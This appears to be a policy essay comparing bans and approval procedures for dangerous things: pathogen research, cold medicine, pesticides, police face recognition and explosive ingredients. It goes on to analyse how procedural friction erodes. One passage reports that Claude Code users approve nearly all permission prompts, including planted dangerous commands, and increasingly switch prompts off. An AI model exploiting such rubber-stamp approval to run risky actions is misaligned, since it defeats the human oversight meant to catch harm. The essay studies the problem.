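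RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reported "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. That rating requires at least two supporting studies and none that contradict them (The Trace, 2020). RAND's fifth and final review, released in January 2026, covers 207 studies. According to We Are The Mighty, it associates waiting periods with fewer suicides and some reduction in homicides. RAND's announcement of the review (2026) instead highlighted stronger evidence that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides. Such laws require an application, which in some states creates its own wait. "Moderate" seems a fair description of the evidence on suicide but rather generous for homicide, given how little effect the later model found.

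Longer waits do not seem to work better. The study of non-fatal injuries cites research in which waits of two to seven days were the most effective. That would make sense if most of the benefit comes from letting an impulse pass, but states with longer waits may differ in other ways.

### Pausing experiments on dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research alters a germ in ways that may make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, but an altered germ could escape from the laboratory. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, bird flu researchers then voluntarily halted their work to give the community time for debate. The halt was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

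In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. NIH later made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. During the pause, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, a federal advisory board recommended a new review process, and outsiders used the time to object.

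NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports that proposals to make such viruses more dangerous then had to pass an extra review before NIH decided on funding. The review committee considered only three projects in its first few years. This may be because few scientists proposed such work or because funding officials referred too little of it.

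The White House announced broader rules in May 2024 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The Dispatch explains that researchers had to identify risky projects themselves and agree with their funding agency on a plan to reduce the risk. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the rules an A minus, but Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he was disappointed at how little the public would learn about the projects. Even a long review gives people little chance to object to an experiment if they don't know what it involves.

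These rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the rules. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would suspend or terminate projects. NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused work concerned antibodies and did not directly involve pathogens.

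### The rules of July 2026

The replacement, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than fourteen months. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. Research that merely "could potentially" lead to such an outcome may go ahead after a new independent body has reviewed it. Before that review, the scientist and an institutional committee must assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work from becoming the prohibited kind. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 if an emergency or national security makes the work urgent.

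Officials ban research that they judge to pose a "substantial risk" and review research where they see a mere possibility of risk, so much depends on how they distinguish the two. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Scientists have good reason to be cautious, since those who violate the policy can lose their federal funding and be barred from more for up to five years. Each year the review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work falls outside the rules. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Huxiu's source that the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function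 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that stopping the research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

The ban does not cover privately funded work, but an institution that also receives federal money for life sciences must report such projects to the government every year. It also does not cover purely computational research, unless a foreign entity on the government's list of concern is involved. There appears to be no public count of projects that have moved to private funders or other countries since 2014. The government may learn from the new reports how much work is privately funded, but officials will treat them as confidential business information where appropriate.

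It is also unclear whether any of these measures made anyone safer, because serious laboratory accidents are too rare for counting them to show a difference. Suppose each of the eleven projects that got no exception after 2014 had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a serious outbreak, which is probably too high. Stopping all eleven for three years would have prevented 0.033 outbreaks on average, and there would have been about a 97 percent chance of no outbreak even without the pause. The absence of an outbreak is therefore little evidence either way. The pause could still have been worthwhile, because a single pandemic can kill millions.

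It would be more informative to know how often reviewers made scientists change an experiment, and whether the change reduced the danger. The new body's required yearly report on its recommendations could help if it describes the changes and doesn't only count approvals.

### When a delay becomes a ban

The 2025 suspension lasts until the agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body is in place, so it has no fixed end date. The policy allowed 90 days to set up the body, a period that ended on 18 October 2026. It gives 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so that deadline was either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier deadline. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still described the projects as paused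 and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

Each project must then go through its own review. If a project's papers had reached the body on 17 November and the review took the full 90 days, the scientists would have heard the result in mid-February 2027, more than a year and a half after NIH began suspending projects. By then a laboratory may have lost the people who knew how to do the work.

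The harm a delay does depends partly on how quickly the work loses value. If the value halves every h days, a delay of T days leaves 0.5^(T/h) of it. Suppose research on a new outbreak loses half its value every 30 days. A 90-day review then leaves one-eighth of the value, which comes close to a ban. If a study of basic tuberculosis biology loses half its value every five years, the same review leaves 97 percent, and an 18-month pause leaves 81 percent.

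By that calculation the tuberculosis projects should survive a long pause fairly well. But their survival also depends on whether laboratories know when the pause will end. A laboratory that knows it can restart in 18 months can lend out its staff or apply for other grants. Without a date, it may have to let people go, and some projects will never restart even if the government eventually permits them.

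A firm expiry date would help. The order could, for example, require case-by-case review after 180 days unless officials publish their reasons for an extension. Reviewers could still refuse the most dangerous experiments, but officials could no longer prolong the suspension by finishing their paperwork late. The 2014 pause also had no fixed end date, and it lasted more than three years. Ten projects received exceptions after a delay, but the pause effectively banned the other eleven until it ended.

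## Cases where the same danger met both a ban and a procedure

Governments usually respond to a danger with either a ban or a procedure, so there is no evidence of how the other would have worked. But governments have tried both on cold medicine, pesticides, police face recognition and the ingredients of home-made explosives, with one government switching between them or neighbouring governments choosing differently. None of these cases cleanly tests bans against procedures, and for explosives there is hardly any evidence about results.

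### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine is a common decongestant that illegal producers can turn into methamphetamine. In 2004 American police reported more than 24,000 "lab incidents", a count that includes dump sites and discarded equipment as well as working labs. Many states then restricted sales of the medicine, and a federal law did so nationally in 2006. Shops had to keep it behind the counter, check photo ID, record each sale in a logbook and limit how much each customer could buy per day and per month.

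The limits worked at first. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, estimate that the states' own restrictions cut the number of labs by 36 percent. But lab incidents nationwide fell only until 2007 and then rose again, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Producers had found a simpler way to make small batches and had taken up "smurfing", recruiting several people who each buy the legal amount.

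States responded by linking the logbooks electronically, so that stores could refuse a sale to anyone who had reached the limit. In 2011 the main system blocked just under 3 percent of attempted purchases in 11 states. Yet lab incidents in the three states that had used electronic tracking longest, Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee, rose from 1,027 in 2007 to 5,090 in 2011. In Tennessee, a ring of at least eight people used more than 70 false IDs over nine months, and the system blocked only one of their purchases.

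Blocking also deprived the police of some information. Officers in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that they used to look for people who had exceeded the limit and then seek a warrant. Once the software kept everyone under the limit, people buying for a lab were hard to tell apart from people with colds.

Oregon, from July 2006, and Mississippi, from July 2010, went further and required a doctor's prescription. This was a stricter procedure rather than a prohibition, because patients could still get the medicine through a doctor. The manufacturers' trade association describes Mississippi's law as a ban on over-the-counter sales (CHPA, 2021).

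Mississippi's lab incidents fell by 66 percent from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. But between 2009 and 2011 incidents also fell by more than half in every neighbouring state except Tennessee. Part of the fall may have been due to less reporting, because police often reported labs to get federal cleanup money, which ran out for most of 2011.

Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014), in *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs*, dealt with such problems by comparing Mississippi with an artificial state. This was a weighted mix of other places, mostly Kentucky, Tennessee and the District of Columbia, that resembled Mississippi before the law. In the two years after the law, police seized 1,209 small labs in Mississippi, 65 percent fewer than the 3,500 in the artificial state. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if each of the other places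 had passed the law instead, none showed as large a drop. One weakness is that any labs that moved to neighboring Tennessee would count twice, as labs missing from Mississippi and as extra labs in the artificial state.

The law had no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine. About 80 percent of the American supply came from Mexico, so closing small local labs hardly changed how much was for sale. Closing them did prevent fires, burns and contaminated houses, but Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that lab clean-ups and injuries cost the country $61 million in 2005, out of $23 billion for methamphetamine as a whole.

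The evidence on Oregon's prescription rule conflicts. Incidents there had already fallen by 63 percent before the rule began. Using a statistical model, GAO estimated that the rule caused a further fall of more than 90 percent, but it warns that percentage falls from such a low starting point are hard to interpret. A 2012 analysis led by James K. Cunningham found no effect, perhaps because so few labs were left. From 2005 to 2011, incidents also fell by 76 percent in California and 94 percent in Washington, neither of which required a prescription.

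The prescription rule's effect on people with colds is also unclear. Mississippians bought or received about 749,000 packs in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011. Sales of the main alternative decongestant did not rise, so either many of the missing packs had been going to labs or many people went without. (In 2023 an expert panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that the alternative does not work at the usual dose.) By 2012 people with Mississippi IDs had made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states, but even if all of those had been made in a single year, they would account for less than a third of the drop.

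Few patients complained, but both states dropped the rule. Mississippi repealed its law in 2021. Oregon's Senate voted 27 to 2 for repeal that June, the Portland television station KOIN reported, and from January 2022 customers needed only photo ID and an entry in the electronic log.

### Mexico's ban and the move to imports

Mexico tightened its rules on drug precursors in steps, ending with a ban. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) lists the dates, and *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) collects the estimated effects. The figures below are for people entering treatment for methamphetamine use.

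| Step in Mexico | Change in admissions in Mexico | Change in voluntary admissions in Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Import limits, November 2005 | −12% | −11% |
| Closure of a company accused of illegal imports, March 2007 | −56% | −48% |
| Prescription rule, September 2007 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Ban with exceptions such as research, July 2008 | −15% | No clear change |

Shutting down one company apparently had a far larger effect than the ban. However, supply had already collapsed when the ban came, so there was less left for it to prevent, and the effects of three measures in sixteen months are hard to separate. Giommoni criticises the research group behind these estimates for making premature assumptions about when each measure took effect and disregarding other explanations of sudden changes in the market. The table is better evidence that a large importer mattered than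 that bans are weak.

Each country's controls also seem to have pushed production into the other. Giommoni and colleagues cite an estimate that, after the American restrictions, imports rose from about 60 percent of the supply to between 75 and 85 percent in the areas nearest the Mexican border, and from 40 percent to between 60 and 75 percent in the areas farthest away. The imports cancelled 62 to 83 percent of the price rise the restrictions would otherwise have caused. American drug-intelligence officials linked Mexico's restrictions of 2008 and 2009 to the return of small labs in the United States.

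Imported methamphetamine eventually displaced the domestic supply. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* describes Mexican methamphetamine as cheaper and purer than the stimulants it replaced. Overdose deaths involving such stimulants rose by 625 percent in the United States between 2012 and 2019. Fentanyl contributed to many of those deaths, so the increase does not measure the failure of any one rule. Neither a prescription requirement nor a ban on cold medicine in Mississippi could have kept out a finished drug from another country.

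Where in the supply chain a rule applies may matter more than whether it is a ban. Of the 37 measures that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, 5 of the 10 aimed at wholesale trade had an effect, compared with 7 of the 25 aimed at shops. Both closures of rogue companies worked. These counts are crude, since a study with little data can miss a real effect, but a few large suppliers are probably easier to police than millions of customers. The measures that failed often targeted small producers or chemicals that nobody was using.

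### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

In rural Asia, many suicides involve farm pesticides, and people often act on impulse. The World Health Organization and the pesticide industry, among others, promoted locked storage. Farmers can still buy and use any product, but the lock makes it harder for a person in crisis to get to them. A locked box is partly a technical barrier, but it depends on a household procedure, because somebody has to lock it after every use and keep the key from anyone at risk.

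Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, tested lockable containers in a farming district of Sri Lanka. They divided more than 53,000 households into 180 clusters, roughly villages, and randomly chose 90 to receive the containers. Staff installed them in 20,457 households that farmed or had recently used pesticides. Researchers who did not know which villages had containers then collected self-poisoning cases from hospitals, police and coroners for three years.

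Among people aged 14 or over, there were 611 cases of pesticide self-poisoning in the villages with containers and 641 in the others. Adjusted for population and past rates, the rate was 7 percent lower in the villages with containers, with a 95 percent interval from a 20 percent fall to an 8 percent rise. The trial therefore makes a large benefit very unlikely, though it does not rule out a small one. There were 82 suicide deaths by any method in the villages with containers and 67 in the others, a difference that could also be due to chance.

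The researchers point out that a lock requires lifelong effort, and that its use seemed to fall from 72 percent of households after one year to 53 percent after three. The real decline may be smaller, because the 53 percent comes from a different and much larger survey that included households storing no pesticide. Of those that did store some, 87 percent said they locked it away always or sometimes, though "sometimes" is a weak standard for a lock. The containers also worked no better in the first year than in the third, so neglect probably does not explain the result. A more likely reason is that the person at risk often lives in the house and knows where the key is.

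Meanwhile the government was removing the most dangerous products from sale. It had banned several in 1995 and 1998, and it phased out three more between 2008 and 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* used police records to compare later suicides with the trend from 2001 to 2010. Pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 per 100,000 people in 2011 to 4.2 in 2015, while suicides by other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1. In 2015 there were about 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected from the earlier trend (95 percent interval 574 to 1,389).

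This is a before-and-after comparison of one country, so other changes may have contributed. For instance, Sri Lanka's civil war ended in 2009, and hospital care may have improved. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) helps separate these explanations using records of 79,780 hospital patients. After the bans on highly hazardous products, pesticides' share of self-poisonings fell by 18 percent, and the proportion of pesticide patients who died fell by 67 percent. A general improvement in people's lives might reduce the number of attempts, but it would not make the remaining ones so much less deadly.

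Better hospital care could have that effect, but it would not explain why the outcome depended on which products the government banned. After bans on pesticides of low toxicity, self-poisoning did not fall and the death rate among patients rose. Perhaps some people used something more dangerous instead. Whatever the reason, a ban chosen without regard to what replaces the product can do harm.

The successful bans seem to have harmed farmers little. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008) examined whether the bans of the 1990s had hurt production, and Pearson and colleagues, summarising the research, report little if any effect on yields. Farmers lost a few brands but could still use less toxic pesticides or control pests in other ways.

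These results favour bans over household locks, but they do not show that bans work better than every procedure. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* reviews 23 studies of pesticide restrictions in 15 countries, and 19 of the studies reported fewer pesticide suicides. The restrictions included licences for people who used pesticides at work, mostly from 1960 to 1975, and later bans. A licence keeps the product out of most homes, whereas the Sri Lankan households with locked containers still had it in the garden and the key indoors.

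### Face recognition in San Francisco and Austin

Rules on face recognition restrain the police who use it. A department can compare a suspect's photograph with a database of faces, and some systems can pick a wanted person out of live video. Police can arrest an innocent person because of a wrong match, or correctly identify someone who was only attending a protest and expose them.

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019. The ban did not cover businesses, private individuals, or federal agencies at the airport and port, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Austin, Texas, banned police use in 2020.

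In 2024 The Washington Post reviewed police documents from San Francisco and Austin. San Francisco's police told the county's board of supervisors that they had asked outside agencies for at least five searches. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to* identifies the agencies as a regional intelligence centre and the police of neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches found a match. Austin's police received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department and apparently got some matches, according to the Post's findings as quoted by Techdirt.

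These are minimum figures, since they cover only requests that left a trace. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it." There is also no count of how many searches the police would have run without a ban, so the share that moved elsewhere cannot be calculated. If San Francisco police would have run 100 a year, five requests in four years would mean that a little over 1 percent of the banned searches happened elsewhere. If the true number of requests were ten times higher, the share would be 12.5 percent, and the ban would still have prevented most searches. The known evasions do not show that the bans failed.

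The requests show that enforcement was weak. A San Francisco police spokesman told the Post that they had broken the city's rule and that the department had not authorised them, but the department faced no consequences. An officer can email a colleague in the next town to ask for a search, much as police have done with number plates. How far a ban forbids this depends on its wording. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found police who believed they could still benefit from the technology.

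### From a ban to approvals in New Orleans

New Orleans comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same police force worked first under a ban and then under a procedure. The city council banned police use of face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in murders, it allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes, subject to approval. Examiners at a state intelligence centre ran the searches, and the police had to report them to the council.

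The police made little use of the technology under these rules. Alfred Ng of Politico reported in 2023 that they had made 19 requests between October 2022 and August 2023, of which 15 went ahead. Six produced a match, three of the matches were wrong, and the searches led to one arrest. The procedure may have limited searches to serious cases, or officers may have stopped requesting them because the results were slow and usually useless. These figures don't show which explanation is right.

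Officers also had an easier source in Project NOLA, a private non-profit that ran more than 200 cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that the network had been sending alerts directly to officers' phones since early 2023. Project NOLA said in its own posts that face recognition had played a part in at least 34 arrests, and the police had not included those cases in their reports to the council. The police superintendent had suspended the alerts in April 2025 while the department checked whether they complied with the city's rules.

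The approval procedure therefore covered a handful of searches of still photographs, while more intrusive surveillance continued outside it. A ban on police running searches would have left the same gap. To close it, the council would have needed a rule about what officers may receive, whoever operates the cameras. Such a rule could also deprive police of help in finding fugitives. After ten men escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, Project NOLA's cameras identified two of them in the French Quarter, and police soon caught one.

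### The European Union's rule on live face recognition

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts a ban and a procedure in the same article. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live face recognition and other live biometric identification in places open to the public, with some exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking. They may also use it to counter an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

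The police can use the cameras under an exception only if the member state has first passed a law permitting it. The state may choose a stricter rule or allow none of the exceptions. The police must then assess the effect on people's rights, register the system and get permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they can start before getting permission, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

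The rule is thus a complete ban in a country that passes no such law and a warrant system in one that does. The warrant system carries the usual risk that a busy judge will approve nearly everything. The 24-hour allowance adds another risk, because an official may find it hard to refuse a search that has already located the suspect. But having to delete the results after a refusal gives police a reason not to start a search on a weak case.

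Searches of recorded footage fall under separate, looser rules, which creates a temptation to record a crowd, wait a few minutes and call the search retrospective. To prevent this, the Act treats short delays as live use if they serve to get round the ban, but it sets no threshold in minutes. National authorities must report on live use every year, and their reports should eventually show how many applications judges refuse. They will omit undeclared searches, as the reports to the New Orleans council did.

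### Explosive ingredients in the European Union

Some chemicals in household and hobby products can also be used in home-made bombs. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) traces the EU's controls on them to a 2008 action plan. From September 2014, a regulation restricted the public's access to the most worrying ones, but let each member state choose whether to ban sales to the public, require a licence, or, for some products, only require the seller to register the buyer and the purchase. Professional users could still buy them.

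A 2019 law removed registration from February 2021. European Union rules now ban members of the public from acquiring, possessing or using the restricted substances, though a state may still license some of them. The licensing authority must consider whether the applicant has a real need and whether a safer product would do, and it must look into the applicant's background.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) gives two main reasons for replacing the old system: different national rules were liable to obstruct trade within the EU, and the existing controls had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring" the ingredients for home-made explosives. The Commission, which proposed the regulation, also wanted to clarify what the rules required of shops and other suppliers. Its proposal followed the attacks in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016, in which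 the bombers used home-made explosives.

The trade argument supports having a single rule but doesn't favour any particular one, and the 2019 law still lets neighbouring countries choose between a ban and licences. The security argument better explains why registration was removed. A register is an audit log, so by the time an official reads an entry, the buyer already has the material, and an attacker who expects to die has little reason to care that his name is recorded. A licence requires a check before the sale. Registration might still help the police find accomplices, or stop a plotter who needs several weeks, but only if someone reads the entries quickly.

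Some countries had stricter rules than others from 2014 to 2021, but bombings, like laboratory accidents, are too rare for a useful comparison between them, and a plotter can buy in one country and strike in another. Police could learn more by sending people to attempt purchases without the right papers, and by counting how often licence applicants withdraw or accept a safer product. The Commission's argument against registration is convincing, but there is much less evidence for it than for Sri Lanka's bans.

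### What differed between the cases

The available substitutes explain these results better than the form of the rule does. Sri Lankan farmers had good replacements for the banned pesticides, while most of what remained within reach of a person in crisis was less deadly. With cold medicine, patients had a poor alternative and drug users had a better one. A legislature would do well to study the substitutes for both legitimate and harmful uses before choosing between a ban and a procedure. The entries below are judgments, and those for explosives are the least certain.

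| | Cold medicine | Pesticides | Police face recognition | Explosive ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitutes for legitimate users | Poor: the main alternative hardly works | Good: less toxic products, with little loss of yield | Mixed: ordinary detective work, which is slower | Often good: safer products for many household uses |
| Substitutes for harmful users | Plentiful: imported methamphetamine | Mostly less deadly, with little switching to other methods | Plentiful: neighbouring forces and private networks | Some: theft, purchases abroad or other weapons |
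| Number of legitimate users | Millions of people with colds | Many farmers, but few who needed the banned products | A limited number of police officers | Few among the public, since professionals are exempt |
| Ease of enforcing a ban | Hard in shops and across state borders, easier with large importers | Fairly easy, because legal traders sell named products | Hard, because a request to a colleague may leave no trace | Moderate in shops, harder online and across borders |
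| Severity of one misuse | A fire or a poisoned home, with wider harm from many sales | Usually one death | A wrongful arrest, or secret tracking of one person or a crowd | Possibly dozens of deaths |

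## How friction wears down

Erosion, the weakening of a procedure while its formal rules stay in place, has four main causes. Reviewers start approving requests out of habit, exceptions become the normal route, officials in a hurry reduce a slow step to a formality, and paperwork that used to take effort becomes easy to produce.

### Habit

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and doctors can override the warning. At one large teaching hospital, the software produced 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2 percent of them, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. But when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of cases. Half of the alerts concerned the same two types of blood thinner being prescribed together,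 and many were false alarms because the software compared prescriptions over too long a period or ignored facts about the patient.

A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of carelessness. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often in a group of primary care practices, and judged 68 percent of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harm such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Doctors who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the true ones too. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance of alerts fell by about 30 percent with each additional alert during a patient's visit.

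The passage of time alone does not seem to make doctors accept fewer alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors accepted 60 percent of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, although the yearly number rose from 232 to 612. They accepted about 96 percent when the patient had no record of taking such a painkiller before, but 40 percent when there was a record. This looks more like judgment than automatic dismissal, since a patient who has already tolerated the drug is probably at less risk.

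Anthropic, an AI company, measured habit more directly with its coding agent, Claude Code, which runs commands on the user's computer and can ask permission before each one. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so we can learn as little from that figure as from the approval rate for warrants. But in a study with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was a fake that showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the fakes shown early in a session and about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more requests.

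The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been fast clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. Still, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so getting tired during the session cannot be the main explanation. They may already have had the habit from years of clicking through similar boxes.

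Users are less passive about larger decisions, and reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. A rejection may only mean that the user wants a different design, but the rate suggests that people still read requests when they receive few of them and the answer affects their work.

### Exceptions that become the normal route

Many Claude Code users have reduced the number of permission requests they see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

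The FBI's controls on access to phone records weakened in a similar way. An agent normally needed a national security letter to get someone's call records in a national security investigation. The agent had to document the reasons, get approval from a supervisor and an FBI lawyer, and have one of a limited number of senior officials sign the letter. After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI's New York office began sending phone companies "exigent letters" instead, in which it cited an emergency, asked for the records at once and promised a grand jury subpoena later.

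Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that one unit at FBI headquarters sent at least 722 exigent letters between March 2003 and November 2006, seeking records on more than 2,000 phone numbers. Many of the letters did not concern an emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested the subpoena that the letter promised. No supervisor or lawyer had to review the letters.

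Employees of three phone companies worked in the unit's office, an arrangement a senior counterterrorism official compared to "having the ATM in your living room". They sometimes drafted the letters for agents to sign. Agents often skipped the letter and asked for records by email, by phone, in person or on Post-it notes. They requested records on at least 3,500 numbers this way, and sometimes the company's employee invited them to look at the screen.

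When the inspector general's staff asked why people had signed letters they knew to be false, some said they thought somebody else had approved them. Others had inherited the practice and felt unable to change it. FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004, but did not stop them and later approved a revised version. By 2006 the FBI had a large backlog of requests with no legal paperwork, so it issued 11 "blanket" letters to cover records it already held, some for more than three years. The law does not allow such retroactive approval.

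Some of the requests concerned serious terrorist threats, so the FBI did need a fast way to get records. But agents could get the same records this way as through the slower process, and they lost nothing if they never followed up with a subpoena. The European Union's rule on live face recognition avoids this problem by requiring police to delete their results if permission is refused, but it works only if somebody checks that police apply for permission.

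### Pressure for speed

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered extra safeguards against the unauthorised launch of nuclear missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, alleged in 2004 that the US Air Force fitted its Minuteman missiles with a coded lock but kept the code at eight zeros from 1962 to 1977, because it worried more about obstacles to a prompt launch than about an unauthorised one. The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

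Blair (2015) replied with quotations from Air Force documents. According to the 1973 manual, crews kept the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for entering a different code, which suggests that the switches stayed at 00000000 during a launch too. A crew member turned one switch to unlock the missiles, and then the crew turned their launch keys. The March 1978 checklist does have a step for entering a code. The official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describes a 1977 plan to remove the code from the launch centre, so that crews would have to receive it with the launch order.

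These documents strongly suggest that before 1977 a crew already had everything it needed to unlock the missiles, whatever the code was. They are much weaker evidence that the Air Force wanted this for the sake of speed.

If Blair was right, this lock offered no real protection from the start, so it did not wear down gradually. But the same pressure can weaken a procedure that works. Crews would notice the delay from entering a code in every drill, but nobody would see the unauthorised launches it prevented. An official who removes the step gets the benefit at once, while the added risk may not show for decades.

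### Cheaper paperwork

A police sergeant in Oklahoma City used to spend 30 to 45 minutes writing up a search. Fortune (2024) reported that software had drafted one of his reports in eight seconds from his body camera's audio, and that he thought the report was better than he could have written. Mark43, whose software serves more than 300 public safety agencies, also sells a report-drafting tool, according to Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*.

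Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that police reports affect warrants by shaping judges' decisions about probable cause. An officer can turn a polished report into an affidavit with little extra work, and could use software similar to AI report-writing tools to do so. The National Center for State Courts' *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* already offers judges guidance on applications that contain AI-generated information.

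Faster writing helps when the writing was only drudgery, but it causes trouble when the effort also screened applicants. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, an 11-unit ordeal deters an applicant who would gain only 10. If software reduces the burden to 1 unit, that person applies too, and the reviewer needs another way to tell applicants apart. The quality of the writing won't help much, because software can make a weak case read as smoothly as a strong one.

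Two studies of Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs, show this happening. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before AI writing tools became common, workers who put more effort into an application wrote proposals better tailored to the job and were more likely to complete it successfully. Employers evidently knew this, since a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. After the tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted success. In a simulation where written applications carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

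*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the AI writing tool that the platform launched in April 2023. The tool helped the least skilled writers most, and most users sent its drafts with little or no editing. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52 percent. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which those were, so workers who still put in the effort got less credit for it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake but favour established workers over newcomers.

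Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, at least in the first months. But the loss of information matters for any approval process that relies on a written justification. Reviewers who can no longer learn much from the justification need evidence that someone else can confirm, such as a case file or a signed contract. A newcomer with an honest purpose may not have such evidence.

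When applications take less work to write, applicants also submit more of them. Suppose a judge has an hour for 20 warrant applications, or three minutes each, which is about the median review time in Utah. If the number of applications doubles, the judge must either read each one in 90 seconds or leave half of them waiting. Refusals also deter less, because an applicant can have software rewrite a rejected application and resubmit it immediately.

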